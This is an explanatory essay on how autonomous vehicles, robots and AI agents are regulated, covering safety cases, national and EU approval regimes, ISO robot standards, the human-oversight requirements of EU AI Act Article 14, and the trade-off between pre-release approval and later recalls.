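A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists the subjects that a case should cover and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate. A small part of a robotaxi's case might look like this:

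- **Claim:** the car illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters.
- **Argument:** the car detects the bus, stops, and stays stopped until its own sensors detect that the stop arms have folded. A remote answer alone cannot release it.
- **Evidence:** 30,000 representative encounters without a violation, tests with hidden or broken bus lights, and a comparison of the car's logs with bus-camera recordings.

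An assessor should look for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the simulated buses might be easier to recognise than real ones, or all the encounters might predate an important software change. UL 4600 also calls for measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. If cars passed two buses in the next 1,000 encounters, the developer would have to reconsider the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

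The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants it to succeed. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation still prefers safety cases to fixed performance standards for driverless trucks, because experts have not agreed on what to measure or how to test it. This lack of agreement is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but not to let them assess the results alone.

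### Britain, the European Union, the UN and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a car can count as self-driving. The test, which the Act takes from the law commissions, is whether the car can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring. An authorised company is responsible for the driving, and a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for it while the system is engaged. If nobody is in the driving seat, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for trial passenger services before then.

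The Act also makes it an offence to withhold or misrepresent important safety information. Cruise was accused of withholding such information in California. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused a video of the crash before the part in which the car dragged the pedestrian.

In the European Union, an approval authority in a member state examines a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires an assessment of the maker's safety management, documents and tests, as well as evidence that any simulator used is credible. As adopted, it covered only small series, up to 1,500 vehicles of a type a year for passenger cars. Under these rules, a remote operator may help the car but not drive it. National and local authorities still decide where a robotaxi service may run.

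The UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in service. Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the whole process in each one. The United States is not party to the agreement behind that system. It belongs to a separate one, under which countries adopt global rules into their own law, and this allows it to keep letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

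China relies on pilot programs to regulate automated cars. A carmaker and the company that will use its vehicles apply together, and the industry ministry and other authorities decide which models may run and where. In December 2025, the ministry approved the first two Level 3 models for use on certain roads at limited speeds. Cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have their own rules for driverless services.

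The Chinese transport ministry's 2023 trial guidelines allow operators of fully automated taxis to replace the safety driver with remote staff if the city agrees, with at least one person for every three cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 people on duty for its 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The Chinese ratio would have required 1,000. That many staff would make long queues for help less likely but would remove much of the saving from driverless operation.

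### Standards for robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including its tools, fences and nearby workers. The robot's maker can't know whether a customer will attach a sponge or a blade, so the company that installs the robot must assess the finished workplace.

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, which are closer to a robot that loads a dishwasher. It dates from 2014, before vision-language-action models, and ISO has been revising it. Neither standard deals adequately with a robot that falls when its power is cut. ISO is drafting 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. Until that standard is finished, makers of humanoids have to justify their own solutions to problems such as the emergency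 stop.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the maker assesses the risks, compiles the documents and declares that the product complies. The maker must involve an outside body if a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function.

It is debatable whether this includes a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. A maker can reduce the uncertainty by using conventional sensors and controllers for the safety functions. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also provides for a supervisory function, where relevant, that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine or send it to a safe position. It doesn't require that person to watch all the time.

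The United States has no general approval process for robots. Occupational safety law requires employers to protect workers. A company must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a household product may create a substantial hazard.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 sets out human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk". It has five paragraphs:

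1. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
3. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The developer can build them in, specify them for the user organisation to carry out, or do both.
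4. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:
   - understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
   - remain aware that they may trust it too much;
   - interpret its output correctly;
   - decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
   - intervene, or stop it in a safe state.
5. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

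The paragraph on abilities is the hardest to meet for a robot, because the developer would need to show the supervisor something slower and clearer than motor commands, such as the next step in words. The reference to a safe state also rules out a simple power switch if cutting the power would make a humanoid fall on someone. But the article doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no reaction time or detection rate. A company could meet the wording with a screen and a stop button that fail in practice, unless it tests whether supervisors catch faults in time.

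Article 14 does not apply directly to ordinary road vehicles. Vehicle approval law covers them, and the Act requires the Commission to take the Act's oversight requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. Under the 2024 text, a robot is high-risk if product law requires an outside assessment and the robot's AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. A robot arm that relies on a separate sensor for safety may therefore fall outside Article 14 even if a VLA controls every movement. Some uses, such as evaluating workers, are high-risk regardless of the machine.

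The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The deadline for systems that are high-risk because of their use moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. The negotiations covered whether to treat machinery like road vehicles, so a robot maker needs to check the amended lists before assuming that Article 14 applies directly.

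### Agents in games and simulators

No comparable safety approval exists for an agent that acts only in a game, and the AI Act does not class ordinary game-playing as high-risk. If the agent talks to other players, however, the Act's transparency rules generally require that they be told it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of the underlying general-purpose model have separate duties.

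The game publisher's terms usually matter more in practice. They may forbid automated play, and a developer that breaks them can lose its account. Copyright and privacy law still apply to recorded games and conversations. Pursuing a game score doesn't make it legal for an agent to break into another computer.

### Approval before release or recalls afterwards

The best argument for self-certification is that waiting for approval can lead to deaths. By Waymo's reported rates, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a six-month approval process kept a fleet like Waymo's from driving four million miles a week, about 320 more injury crashes would happen. Software updates can also correct a whole fleet within days, and each one can make an existing approval out of date.

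The calculation assumes that the new system is as safe as Waymo's. If it crashed twice as often as human drivers, releasing it six months earlier would cause about 390 additional injury crashes. A regulator needs evidence to tell which case applies, and a new company has the least. Recalls also happen only after people have been exposed to the defect. Austin had recorded 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses before the company filed its recall in December 2025.

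California's experience shows the risk of relying on approval alone, because Waymo had its permits when its cars entered the closed freeway lanes. No examiner could have anticipated every kind of closure, and later software changed the system that the DMV had approved. A regulator therefore also needs operating data and the power to quickly restrict one part of a service.

The amount of proof required before release should depend on how much harm a fault could cause before someone corrects it. A driverless lorry or a humanoid robot that carries hot oil around children justifies an independent assessment before release. A small delivery robot limited to walking pace could be released in a small fleet on the maker's own declaration that it is safe, provided that the maker reports failures and a regulator can halt the deployment. For a game agent on a private server, a saved game and an isolated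 computer are enough.
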